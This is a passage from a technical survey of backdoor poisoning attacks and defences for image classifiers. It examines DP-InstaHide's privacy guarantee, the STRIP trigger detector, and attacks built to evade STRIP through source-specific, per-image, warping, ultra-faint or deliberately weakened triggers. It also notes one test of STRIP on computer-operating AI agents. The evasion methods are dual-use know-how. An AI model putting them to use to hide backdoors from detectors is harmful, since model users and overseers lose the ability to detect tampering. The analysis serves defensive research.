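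*Flareon* (2022) describes another small change to augmentation code, which uses motion-based triggers and leaves the labels and the loss function unchanged. The check proposed by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examines how the program computes the loss, so it would probably miss both this attack and the simple transformations, which alter the images before that step. Rance and colleagues recommend that developers inspect both the source code of an augmentation library and the images it produces.

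## Adding noise to mixed images: the DP-InstaHide guarantee

Four-way mixup nearly stopped gradient matching until the attacker prepared for it, so mixing alone gives developers no assurance against the next attack. Borgnia and colleagues tried to provide that assurance by adding random noise to the mixed images and proving that the result is differentially private. They started from InstaHide, a method for hiding training images, which other researchers had already broken.

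### InstaHide and the attack on it

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) designed *InstaHide* to let organisations such as hospitals train a network together without showing each other their images. They found that mixup alone doesn't hide an image. If pixel values are centred on zero, an observer can multiply two mixtures pixel by pixel and add up the products. The total is close to zero if the mixtures have nothing in common, but clearly positive if they share an image. The observer can then average the mixtures that share an image until the other images fade.

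InstaHide therefore adds a second step, which randomly flips the signs of pixel values. It first mixes an image with k − 1 others, some of which may come from a public collection. Each mixed value then keeps or changes its sign with equal probability, so −0.2 either stays at −0.2 or becomes 0.2. InstaHide chooses new images to mix in and new signs every time it encodes an image. It also mixes the labels, but isn't designed to hide them.

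Random sign flips hide only the sign of each pixel, so Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, made them irrelevant by taking every pixel's absolute value. They then trained a network to recognise when two encoded images shared an original, used it to group the encodings, and solved a system of equations for the original pixels. Huang and colleagues had published 5,000 encoded images, made from 100 private ones, as a challenge, and the attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 originals.

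Mixing more images into each encoding made the attack stronger, presumably because each original then appeared in more encodings. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that ordinary augmentation defeats this attack, but introduces another that still recovers the images. InstaHide had meanwhile won a Bell Labs Prize, and Carlini objected in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize* that it isn't private under any definition he and his co-authors could state.

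Carlini and colleagues also proved that no encoding can hide everything and still be useful for training. An adversary can always find two training sets that differ in one example and tell their encodings apart slightly more often than by guessing. Differential privacy allows some of this leakage but limits it, while InstaHide set no limit.

### The mechanism and its theorem

DP-InstaHide replaces the sign flips with noise. The program draws k different training images at random, averages them with equal weights and adds a random number to every pixel value:

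z = (1/k)(x₁ + … + xₖ) + η

Each value of the noise η follows a Laplace distribution with density proportional to e^(−|η|/σ), so σ is the average size of the noise. The program makes T noisy mixtures, and the network trains on them instead of the original images.

Differential privacy still holds after any processing that doesn't go back to the original data. A network trained on the mixtures would therefore have the same guarantee, whatever its design. This would be an advantage over DP-SGD, which rules out batch normalisation.

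Let n be the number of training images. The theorem assumes that any two images are at most 1 apart in ℓ₁ distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. Under that condition, the set of T mixtures satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy with

ε = T · max(A, B) ≤ T/(kσ)

where

A = ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ)))

B = −ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(−1/(kσ)))

A is always at least as large as B, so only A matters in practice.

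The proof compares a training set D with a set D′ that lacks one image, x₀. A mixture drawn from D includes x₀ with probability k/n. Otherwise, it has the same distribution as a mixture drawn from D′. Replacing x₀ with another image moves the average by at most 1/k, because each image has a weight of 1/k and no two images are more than 1 apart. A shift of that size changes the Laplace density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(kσ)).

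Putting the two cases together, the density of any mixture under D is at most

1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ))

times its density under D′. The logarithm of this factor is A, and the same argument in the other direction gives B. With T independent mixtures the factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, which accounts for the T in the formula.

### Is the guarantee k times stronger?

Borgnia and colleagues say that k-way mixing makes the guarantee at least k times stronger than noise alone. Their baseline is the standard method of adding Laplace noise to each image once, which has ε = 1/σ, and they say that their theorem gives the same value at k = 1. But the theorem's value, T/(kσ), equals 1/σ at k = 1 only if T is also 1, which means making a single noisy image when a training set needs thousands.

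The table gives both versions of the theorem's ε for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, calculated from the formulas with n = T = 50,000 and σ = 1. Adding noise to each image once would give ε = 1.

| Mixture width k | Looser bound, T/(kσ) | Exact formula, T · A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 6,250 | 1.07 |

The factor of k appears in the looser bound, which is thousands of times too high here. By the exact formula, mixing four images instead of using single images lowers ε by about a third. No mixture width in the table does as well as adding noise to each image once.

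Each image has a quarter of the weight in a four-way mixture but appears in four times as many mixtures, so the two effects roughly cancel. The exact figure is higher at k = 1 because the program draws images at random and may pick the same one repeatedly. This matters less with wider mixtures.

The result holds for every σ. Since the logarithm is concave, A is at least (k/n) · 1/(kσ) = 1/(nσ), so with T = n the theorem's ε is at least 1/σ for every k. A better proof couldn't lower the theorem's ε, because a dataset whose other images are all identical and at distance 1 from x₀ reaches that value exactly. Mixing can still help under a definition of differential privacy that allows a small δ, which lets the guarantee exclude very unlikely outcomes, but this theorem has δ = 0.

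The 2021 workshop paper by Borgnia and colleagues has the same theorem and comparison, and they still claim guarantees "at least k times stronger" in the abstract of the 2022 version.

T = 50,000 is also generous, since it covers only one pass through the data. Borgnia and colleagues trained for 40 epochs in their gradient-matching experiments. Mixup normally draws new mixtures in every epoch, which would make T two million and ε 40 times as large, raising it from 1.14 to about 45 at k = 4 and σ = 1.

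### The theorem's units and the size of an image

A value of σ = 1 is a lot of noise, because the theorem measures noise against the distance between whole images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number lies between 0 and 1, a black picture and a white one are 3,072 apart. To satisfy the theorem's condition, we have to divide both the images and the noise by 3,072.

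The experiments used noise with a scale of up to 32/255 per colour value. At 16/255, the setting in their best result, σ is about 0.00002 after rescaling. With four-way mixtures and n = T = 50,000, 1/(kσ) is 12,240 and ε is about 612 million for one epoch. Even ε = 10 rules out almost nothing, so this guarantee provides no useful protection.

With so little noise, the looser bound is almost exact, and four-way mixing makes ε about four times smaller than drawing single images at random does, reducing it from 2.4 billion to 612 million. Adding the same noise to each image once gives a much lower ε of 48,960, but all three values are too large for a useful guarantee.

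Borgnia and colleagues plotted ε for mixture widths from 1 to 8 and noise scales from 4/255 to 32/255, on an axis running from about 5 to 5 million. Putting the per-pixel noise scales directly into the exact formula as σ gives values from 14 to 2.6 million, which fits that axis. They therefore seem to have plotted the formula without rescaling, as if two whole images could differ by no more than 1. Even the lowest value, ε = 14, would give almost no protection, because the formula from Ma and colleagues then guarantees only that a single poisoned image can't reduce the attacker's cost below about a millionth of its value on clean data.

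A guarantee limited to small alterations would be easier to achieve. The gradient-matching attacker changes each colour value by at most 16/255, so a poisoned image differs from the original by at most 193 in total, rather than 3,072. With noise of the same scale and four-way mixtures, the formula still gives an ε of about 38 million.

A useful guarantee, such as an ε of 1.14 with four-way mixtures, requires σ = 1 in the theorem's units, so the average noise on each colour value would be 3,072 times the whole range from black to white. No network could learn from such images. A guarantee against 500 poisoned images would need far more noise.

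### Labels without noise

The theorem's mechanism produces only images. Training also needs their labels, which mixup averages in the same way, but Borgnia and colleagues add no noise to the labels.

Suppose only one image in the training set has the label "frog". Any four-way mixture that contains it has a label that is a quarter frog. Removing the image makes such a label impossible, so no finite ε covers the images and labels together. The theorem therefore gives no protection against an attacker who adds mislabelled examples, even if the images carry enough noise. ALIBI adds noise only to labels, so its guarantee doesn't cover the images.

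An attacker who alters images and leaves their labels correct can't exploit this directly. But the mixed labels still reveal which classes went into each mixture, which weakens the guarantee. The theorem relies on each image having only a k/n chance of being in a given mixture, which is 4 in 50,000 for CIFAR-10. If the label shows that all four images are trucks, each of the 5,000 truck images has a 4 in 5,000 chance. Allowing for this in the worst case raises ε at σ = 1 from 1.14 to about 11.

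### What the noise did in experiments

The defence can still work even though its guarantee is empty. Borgnia and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an adaptive version of gradient matching. The attack succeeded less often as they mixed more images and added more noise, with success rates on their chart ranging from roughly 90 per cent down to about 20.

The DP-InstaHide paper says that the theory predicts these results "surprisingly well". The theory does predict the direction, but its ε varies by a factor of more than 100,000 over the same settings, and every value implies practically no protection. A much simpler explanation, that mixing and noise both make the poison harder to learn, predicts the same trend.

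The strongest result came from combining noise with MaxUp and cutout. Adding noise at a scale of 16/255 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero. Noise also improved protection when combined with CutMix.

This is useful evidence about gradient matching, but it doesn't support the theorem, because the theorem covers averaged images and MaxUp with cutout doesn't average any. If they ran 20 attacks, as in their other CIFAR-10 tests, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 17 per cent. They also give few details of how the attacker prepared for the noise, so a better-prepared attacker might still succeed.

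The noise also reduces accuracy, on top of the six percentage points lost to MaxUp alone. The paper's chart of the noisy combinations covers error rates from about 10 to 30 per cent.

The size of the noise helps explain why an attack can fail even when the guarantee provides no useful bound. The average noise on each colour value is 16/255, which is also the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. Mixing four images shrinks the attacker's change to a quarter of its original size, so the noise hides it in any single pixel.

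The guarantee, however, has to hold against an observer who knows the attacker's pattern and the clean images in the mixture. This observer can add up the evidence from all 3,072 values. If the poison shifts every value by the full 16/255, its total effect in the mixture is 768 times that amount, while the standard deviation of the summed noise is about 78 times that amount. The effect is nearly ten standard deviations, so the observer can detect the poison in a single mixture. A network in training isn't given the attacker's pattern or the clean images, but it does learn patterns, and the attacker tries to exploit them.

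All these tests with noise used gradient matching. A backdoor with a bright patch should be harder to hide, because the patch stands out far more than a change of 16/255. ART, an open-source library of machine-learning attacks and defences, includes its own version of DP-InstaHide and a small independent test of it. The test uses 7,500 MNIST digits and adds digits with a small trigger pattern, which make up about a third of the enlarged training set. Each marked digit has the label of the next digit up, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

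The defence used two-way mixup and a noise scale of 0.3, nearly five times the 16/255 that stopped gradient matching. Over five epochs of training, it had these effects:

| Training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.76% | 97.32% |
| Two-way mixup with noise | 33.73% | 94.08% |

The backdoor still worked on a third of the marked digits, even though the attacker had made no preparations. The developers ran the demonstration once and didn't test mixing and noise separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The theorem gives an ε of about 15 million per epoch for these settings, once we rescale for the 784 pixels in each digit.

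### Mixing with a valid guarantee

Other researchers have combined mixing with noise in ways that avoid some of these problems, though mainly to protect privacy. In *NeuroMixGDP*, Li, Cao and Yao limit the length of both the data and the labels before averaging, then add noise to both. They also explain why DP-InstaHide's equal weights matter. With random weights, one image may make up almost all of a mixture, so the noise must be large enough to hide a whole image, whereas with equal weights it has to hide only 1/k of one.

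Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when enough noise is added to the pixels to give a meaningful guarantee. They tested DPMix, an earlier method published by Kangwook Lee and colleagues in 2019, which averages raw images and adds noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.92 per cent at ε = 8, compared with 79.22 per cent for the same kind of network without privacy.

NeuroMixGDP mixes features instead of pixels. A network trained on other data converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the program then mixes these lists. At ε = 8, accuracy was 90.83 per cent with a 152-layer network, against 95.92 per cent without privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the training data of the network that converts the images, and ε = 8 is too high for the guarantee to withstand many poisons. Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover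 training images or tell which ones the program had used, but did not test poisoning.

A developer might instead combine mixup with DP-SGD. *DP-Mix* (Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works badly. Training on both an image and a mixture that contains it lets the image affect two clipped gradients instead of one. Adding or removing the image can then change the sum of the clipped gradients by up to twice the clipping norm, so the same guarantee needs twice as much noise.

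In their CIFAR-10 tests at ε = 8, ordinary DP-SGD was 72.5 per cent accurate. When they clipped the gradients of images in pairs, which allows mixup within each pair, accuracy was 49.7 per cent without mixup and 50.1 per cent with it. The extra noise lowered accuracy far more than mixup raised it.

Their solution is to make several altered copies of one image, mix the copies with each other, and average all their gradients before clipping. Each original image then affects only one clipped gradient, so DP-SGD keeps its usual guarantee without extra noise. But this loses what made mixing useful against poisoning, because a poisoned image is mixed only with copies of itself. No clean image dilutes the poison, and the label doesn't change.

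A second version also mixes in synthetic pictures, which an image generator makes from a description of each class without seeing the training data. These could dilute a poison without any loss of privacy, as long as nobody has poisoned the generator. Bao and colleagues designed both versions to improve accuracy, so it is an open question how much protection the synthetic pictures would add.

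## STRIP: flagging inputs whose prediction is too stable

A customer who buys or downloads a finished model can blend each new input with clean pictures and check how the model responds, even though they can't mix its training images. Gao and colleagues built STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") on this idea.

An input-agnostic trigger is useful to an attacker because it works on any picture. It will probably also work on a blend of two pictures, and STRIP uses this to detect it. Gao and colleagues show this with their MNIST model, which classifies any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predictions varied widely. When they put the square on the 8 and repeated the four blends, the model predicted 7 every time.

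### How the test works

For each incoming image x, the program draws N clean images t₁, …, t_N at random from a set that the customer has kept aside. It blends each of them with x:

xₙ = a·x + b·tₙ

The weights a and b determine how much of a trigger remains visible, but Gao and colleagues don't state the values they used. The model returns a probability yₙᵢ for every class i in every blend n. The program calculates the entropy of each prediction and averages the results:

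H(x) = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of about 3.32 when they are all equally likely. The program flags x if H(x) is at or below a fixed threshold.

Suppose the model is given a blend of a clean 8 and a 5, and assigns those two digits probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. The entropy of this prediction is 0.97. If the 8 carries the trigger, the model might instead assign 99.9 per cent to the 7 and 0.1 per cent to one other digit, which gives an entropy of about 0.01.

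This formula doesn't directly measure whether the predicted class changes from one blend to the next. If the model classified one blend as a 5 and the next as a 3, with complete certainty each time, both entropies would be 0 and the program would flag the image even if it were clean. So STRIP works only if blending makes the model less certain about clean images. A program could detect the changes by averaging the probabilities over all the blends and taking the entropy of the average, but that isn't the test Gao and colleagues evaluated.

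### Setting the threshold

The customer has no triggered inputs to learn from, so the threshold has to be set using clean images. Gao and colleagues calculate H for a set of clean images and fit a normal distribution to the results. The customer then chooses a false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that the program may flag by mistake.

For the MNIST model with the square trigger, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. In a normal distribution, 1 per cent of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean. A false rejection rate of 1 per cent therefore puts the threshold at

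0.196 − 2.326 × 0.074 ≈ 0.024

Gao and colleagues report a slightly higher threshold of 0.026. Even the mean entropy is low, given that a prediction of 97 per cent for one digit and 3 per cent for another already has an entropy of about 0.19. The network is fairly certain about many blends of clean digits, so the entropies of clean and triggered inputs differ little.

The normal distribution also fits badly at the lower end, where the threshold lies. Entropy can't be negative, but about 0.4 per cent of the fitted curve is below 0. A customer who chose a false rejection rate below that would get a negative threshold, and the program would never flag an input. Gao and colleagues had this problem when they tried a rate of 0.05 per cent.

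*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by ranking the clean entropies. With 2,000 clean images and a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 20th lowest value. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, includes a version of the test, *detection_infer.strip*, that uses the smallest and largest clean entropies as its two thresholds.

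### Results on three sets of images

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. For each dataset, they used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, with 100 blends per input. The backdoors worked on at least 99.86 per cent of triggered inputs. The table shows the false acceptance rate, the share of triggered inputs that STRIP passed as clean, at three false rejection rates.

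| Dataset | Trigger | Mean clean entropy | Missed at 2% false rejection | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 1.1% | 1.85% | – |
| MNIST | Heart, as large as the image | 0.189 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small mark | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large mark | 1.11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small mark | 0.53 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, STRIP missed 1.85 per cent of MNIST digits carrying the square trigger, or 37 out of 2,000. Gao and colleagues write in their discussion that this rate always kept false acceptance below 1 per cent, which is true of the average but not of the square. To get false acceptance for the square below 1 per cent, they had to raise the false rejection rate to 3 per cent, where false acceptance was 0.75 per cent.

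The results on colour photographs are much stronger. With the small mark on CIFAR-10, the highest entropy of any triggered image was below 0.00000001, while the lowest of any clean image was 0.029. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly. Even with zero misses in 2,000 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.18 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

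The network's depth also affected detection. Gao and colleagues repeated the MNIST test on an eight-layer network, and at 1 per cent false rejection STRIP no longer missed any triggered digits. On CIFAR-10 they tried a shallow network with a clean accuracy of only about 70 per cent, and STRIP missed 0.6 per cent of inputs with the large mark, compared with none on the deeper network. They suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more firmly and is more sensitive to changes in clean images.

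Some triggered inputs that STRIP misses would do no harm. In a check of ten triggered images that STRIP had passed on the shallow network, the model assigned only four to the attacker's class. The trigger had failed on the other six.

Gao and colleagues had planted all these backdoors themselves. In the follow-up, they also tested STRIP on a backdoored model that another group had published, with a trigger of only four white pixels. STRIP missed 7.30 per cent of triggered inputs at a false rejection rate of 3 per cent, and 5.95 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. The backdoor worked on 97.44 per cent of triggered inputs, so failed triggers can account for at most 2.56 percentage points of the misses. At the 3 per cent setting, at least 4.74 per cent of triggered inputs must therefore have both fooled the model and passed the test.

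### Time and false alarms

STRIP makes the model classify N extra blended images for every input. Gao and colleagues measured how long this takes on a 20-layer traffic-sign network with N = 10. Making the blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, so the test took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.63 for ordinary classification. Running the test and the ordinary classification one after the other would more than double the time per image, but a system with spare computing power could run them in parallel.

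Ten blends were enough for this model, since every triggered sign still had lower entropy than any clean one. To choose the number of blends, N, without triggered examples, Gao and colleagues suggest increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean entropies stops changing much. This shows when the average has settled, but not whether the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlap. They don't report results with ten blends for the MNIST square, where the two groups overlap even with 100 blends.

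False alarms may be a bigger problem than the time STRIP takes. In the follow-up, Gao and colleagues expect triggered inputs to be very rare in practice. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and STRIP catches every one of them at a false rejection rate of 1 per cent. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 100 triggered ones and 9,999 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 101 would be genuine.

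*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains the same arithmetic with a medical test. If the test is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Axelsson argues that false alarms limit a system for detecting computer break-ins more than missed attacks do, because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore every alarm.

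The false rejection rate would have to be 0.01 per cent for half of STRIP's alarms to be genuine in this example. The customer would need at least 10,000 clean images just to have one below the threshold, and many more to set the threshold reliably. STRIP would probably also miss more triggered inputs on tasks like MNIST, where it already misses some at a 1 per cent false rejection rate.

Unlike Axelsson's security officer, the customer needs only one confirmed triggered input to expose the backdoor, and can then stop using the model. But someone would have to inspect about 100 flagged images, on average, to reach the first triggered one, and might not recognise it. In Gao and colleagues' example of a face-recognition system, the trigger is a pair of black-rimmed glasses, so an inspector would see only a person wearing glasses.

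### Faint, large and multiple triggers

Gao and colleagues also tried to make the trigger harder to detect on CIFAR-10, first by making the small mark more transparent. At 90 per cent transparency the mark was almost invisible, but it still worked on 99.93 per cent of images. With a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent, STRIP missed 0.10 per cent of the images with the trigger. It missed none at transparencies between 50 and 80 per cent.

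A cartoon of Hello Kitty, overlaid on the whole image at 70 per cent transparency, worked as a trigger on 99.98 per cent of images. STRIP could separate the triggered images from clean ones without error, but the gap was narrow. The highest entropy of a triggered image was 0.0024, and the lowest of a clean image was 0.0035.

They then planted ten triggers in one model, each for a different class. At a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent, the highest false acceptance rate for any class was 0.1 per cent. When all ten triggers led to the same class, STRIP again separated clean and triggered images perfectly.

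These results are useful because some other defences have trouble with large triggers or with many triggers at once. But in every test the trigger worked on any image and almost never failed, which is the behaviour STRIP is designed to detect.

### Triggers that work only on chosen classes

A source-specific trigger doesn't behave this way. Gao and colleagues planted one in a CIFAR-10 model to make it classify pictures from seven classes, such as airplanes, cats and frogs, as "horse". The trigger worked on 98.20 per cent of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7 per cent of ships and 12.4 per cent of trucks.

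Blending can weaken such a trigger by changing the rest of the picture. If the program blends a cat image containing the trigger with a truck image, the model may no longer recognise the cat. The trigger then has less effect, and the prediction becomes less certain, as it does for a clean image.

In this test, clean and triggered images still had different entropy distributions, and the images with the lowest entropies were more likely to carry the trigger. Gao and colleagues think a defender with some triggered examples could use this difference. But their customer has none, so they conclude that STRIP is not effective against source-specific triggers. Seven of the ten classes were sources, so most of the images that the program blended in also came from a class on which the trigger worked. A trigger that works on only one class would probably be even harder for STRIP to detect.

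Gao and colleagues had excluded these triggers from the attacks that STRIP is meant to stop. They argue that an attacker who wants to change the classification of particular inputs doesn't need a backdoor, because small calculated changes to each input can fool an ordinary model. They also point out that in federated learning an attacker may not be able to alter other participants' classes.

The first argument is weaker for physical attacks. Gao and colleagues themselves note that a camera may not pick up small calculated changes, whereas a sticker on a sign is easy to see. An attacker who only wants cars to misread stop signs doesn't need the sticker to work on other signs.

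### Training the model to be uncertain

Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on their own defence. The attacker controls training and adds blends of triggered and clean images with random labels, so the model learns to make uncertain predictions on such blends. It still assigns unblended triggered images to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 99.95 per cent of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 86.61 per cent, about the same as with an ordinary backdoor.

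The entropies of clean and triggered images now had similar distributions, so no threshold could separate them well. But the attack had also made the model uncertain about blends of clean images. Their entropies were always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and no longer followed a normal distribution. In the ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger, their mean entropy had been 1.11. Gao and colleagues therefore say that a customer can detect the attack by checking the entropies of clean images, and they found the same abnormal pattern on GTSRB.

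This reply works against their version of the attack, in which the model's predictions are nearly random. It is less convincing in general, because the customer has no clean model of the same kind for comparison. In the ordinary tests, mean entropy on clean inputs ranged from 0.189 to 1.11 depending on the task and trigger, so a moderate shift would be hard to recognise. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that avoids the abnormally high values.

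### What STRIP assumes

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any input, survives blending and produces confident predictions, and that the defender has clean data.

Whether a trigger survives blending seems to depend on its form and on how strongly the attacker trained it into the model. *NCCR* (2025) reports an independent comparison on CIFAR-10, where a perfect score is 1. STRIP scored 0.988 for an ordinary patch, but only 0.742 for a pattern blended into the image and 0.685 for a trigger that imitates a reflection. The last two scores are much worse than the result for the Hello Kitty picture would suggest. A small patch stays concentrated in one place after blending, while the second picture interferes with a faint pattern across the whole image.

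A similar difference appears in *IDEA* (2026), which tests STRIP on AI agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. With a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of clean steps, STRIP caught 93.7 per cent of patch triggers but at most 16.9 per cent of any other kind of trigger.

Training with mixup could also weaken the signal. A network trained this way on poisoned data learns to associate a half-strength trigger with only half of the attacker's label. If STRIP blends a triggered cat equally with a clean frog, the network may divide its prediction between the attacker's class and "frog", just as it divides it between "cat" and "frog" for a clean cat. Both predictions would have an entropy of about 1, so the difference that STRIP relies on would disappear. Gao and colleagues don't report any tests on models trained with mixup.

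STRIP assumes that the backdoor produces a confident prediction, which fails when the backdoor is weak. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) finds that STRIP clearly separates clean and triggered inputs when the attack success rate is high, but the two overlap substantially when it is low. In the follow-up, Gao and colleagues reply that an attacker who accepts a lower success rate gives up the main advantage of a backdoor.

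However, a backdoor can also weaken without any decision by the attacker. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured the success rate of a small, mostly transparent trigger before and after fine-tuning. Retraining every layer reduced it from 72.4 to 30.4 per cent. A customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model might therefore end up with a backdoor that STRIP detects less well but still changes the classification of about three in ten triggered images.

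STRIP's need for clean data is easier to meet because the images it blends in don't have to come from the model's own task. In the follow-up, Gao and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models by blending in traffic signs, and traffic-sign models by blending in CIFAR-10 images. STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered inputs in any of these tests, even at the lowest false rejection rates the researchers tried.

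Setting the threshold is more demanding because it requires clean images like those the model will receive in use. If a customer sets it with daylight photographs and the camera later works at night, the entropies of clean inputs may change. The program could then flag far more than 1 per cent of clean inputs, or miss triggered inputs it would have caught during the day.

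## Attacks that remove STRIP's entropy signal

STRIP catches a triggered input only if the entropy of the model's predictions stays low when STRIP blends other images into the input. An attacker can prevent this by making the trigger depend on the rest of the image, or by using a trigger too fragile to survive blending. An attacker who controls the model can also train it so that its predictions have equal entropy for clean and triggered inputs after blending. Researchers have published attacks of all three kinds. Some were designed to defeat STRIP, while others were designed to hide the trigger from people or other defences and evaded STRIP as a side effect.

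### Triggers that depend on the picture

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first measured how strongly an ordinary trigger dominates a prediction. They put a small box on 200 images from one class of GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, and gave them the attacker's label. These images made up about 0.5 per cent of the training set. The trained network then assigned 54.6 per cent of boxed signs from all classes to the attacker's class, and 98.7 per cent of boxed random pictures that belonged to no class. The network responded to the box almost regardless of the image underneath, and STRIP relies on this behaviour.

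The TaCT attack uses a source-specific trigger. The poisoned data also include pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network learns that the trigger matters only on pictures from the source class. The attacker supplies part of the training data but has no access to the training process. With 2.1 per cent of the training data contaminated, the trigger worked on 97 per cent of pictures from the source class and 12.1 per cent of pictures from other classes.

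Gao and colleagues conceded that STRIP is not effective against source-specific triggers. With such a trigger, the network's internal representation of a triggered picture depends more on the rest of the picture, so it is harder to distinguish from that of an ordinary picture. Tang and colleagues later concluded that STRIP and several other defences do little to hinder an attacker who knows about them.

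The attacker gives up a trigger that works on every input, but may not need one. Tang et al. give the example of a crooked system administrator who wants a face-recognition system to identify him as the CEO, and who gains nothing if the trigger also works for his colleagues.

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, took this dependence further by giving every picture its own trigger. Their attacker trains the classifier together with a second network, g, which produces a trigger g(x) for each image x. If B(x, t) is image x with trigger t on it, the attacker wants, for any two different images xᵢ and xⱼ,

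f(B(xᵢ, g(xᵢ))) = y*  and  f(B(xⱼ, g(xᵢ))) = yⱼ

The trigger made for xᵢ should make the model assign that image the attacker's label y* and have no effect on any other image. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, matching triggers worked on 99.32 to 99.84 per cent of images. With another image's trigger, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 88.16 per cent of images correctly, compared with 94.65 per cent without a trigger, which is about the same as a clean model's accuracy.

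Nguyen and Tran report that these models also evade STRIP. This makes sense because blending changes the picture under the trigger, and the model has learned to ignore a trigger on a picture it wasn't made for. Their attack targeted an assumption that many defences shared at the time, that one fixed trigger works on every input, and they tested it against several defences, including STRIP.

This attack barely reduces accuracy or success rate, but it requires much more access than TaCT. The attacker must control training and then run the second network on every picture they attack. This is feasible for someone who uploads image files, but it would be much harder with a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker can't change whenever the camera's angle does.

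### Triggers that blending destroys

*WaNet* (2021), also by Nguyen and Tran, uses a slight, smooth warping of the whole image as its trigger. Networks easily detect such distortions, which people are poor at noticing. At first the networks learned small pixel-level artefacts left by the warping instead of the warping itself. Nguyen and Tran say that no existing defence could recognise or remove the finished backdoor.

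A warped image differs from the original mainly in the position of its edges and textures. When STRIP blends in an unwarped picture, a second set of edges covers the first, so the network may no longer recognise the distortion. The trigger still works well on unblended images, although in the original attack the attacker trains the model. WaNet's main purpose was to make the trigger invisible, so its resistance to STRIP is largely a side effect.

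*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an even more fragile trigger, which changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary training doesn't teach a network to respond to such a faint pattern, so the attacker modifies a finished network by adding a connection that detects it. Putting the trigger on all test images from one CIFAR-10 class reduced overall accuracy from 81 to 73 per cent. Each of the ten classes contributes about eight percentage points of the original accuracy, so the network must have misclassified nearly every triggered image.

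When STRIP blends another picture into the image, it scrambles a trigger pattern this fine, and the model then treats the image as clean. Ma and colleagues ran STRIP on 20 images from one class, with and without the trigger. The entropies were similar, and STRIP flagged none of the images. This evidence is weak, because zero detections in 20 attempts are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 17 per cent.

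The attack also has practical weaknesses. Anyone who examines the network's structure can find the extra connection, and a common way of rescaling images before classification disrupts the trigger. Ma and colleagues found a workaround for CIFAR-10, but it failed on simpler datasets such as MNIST.

### Accepting a lower success rate

An attacker can also make an ordinary trigger fragile by weakening the backdoor. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Arham Riaz and Ting Yu consider a dishonest supplier who plants a normal backdoor and then partly untrains it, until the trigger works on only a small share of images and clean accuracy has hardly changed. They tested four defences, including STRIP, and all four classified the weakened models as clean.

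Riaz and Yu explain STRIP's failure by testing triggers under increasingly strong perturbation. The triggers in ordinary backdoored models kept working, but those in weakened models soon stopped, and the predictions then became as uncertain as those for clean images. Riaz and Yu show this in charts but don't give false acceptance rates for STRIP.

Gao and colleagues argued that avoiding detection in this way lowers the attacker's success rate. Riaz and Yu reply that the attacker doesn't need a high average success rate. The attacker, who supplied the model, keeps a copy, tries triggered pictures on it and submits only those that work. The customer's model is identical, so it should make the same mistake.

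Suppose the trigger works on 5 per cent of pictures. The attacker would need to try 20 on average to find one it works on, and would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one among 50. The customer can't choose pictures this way without knowing the trigger.

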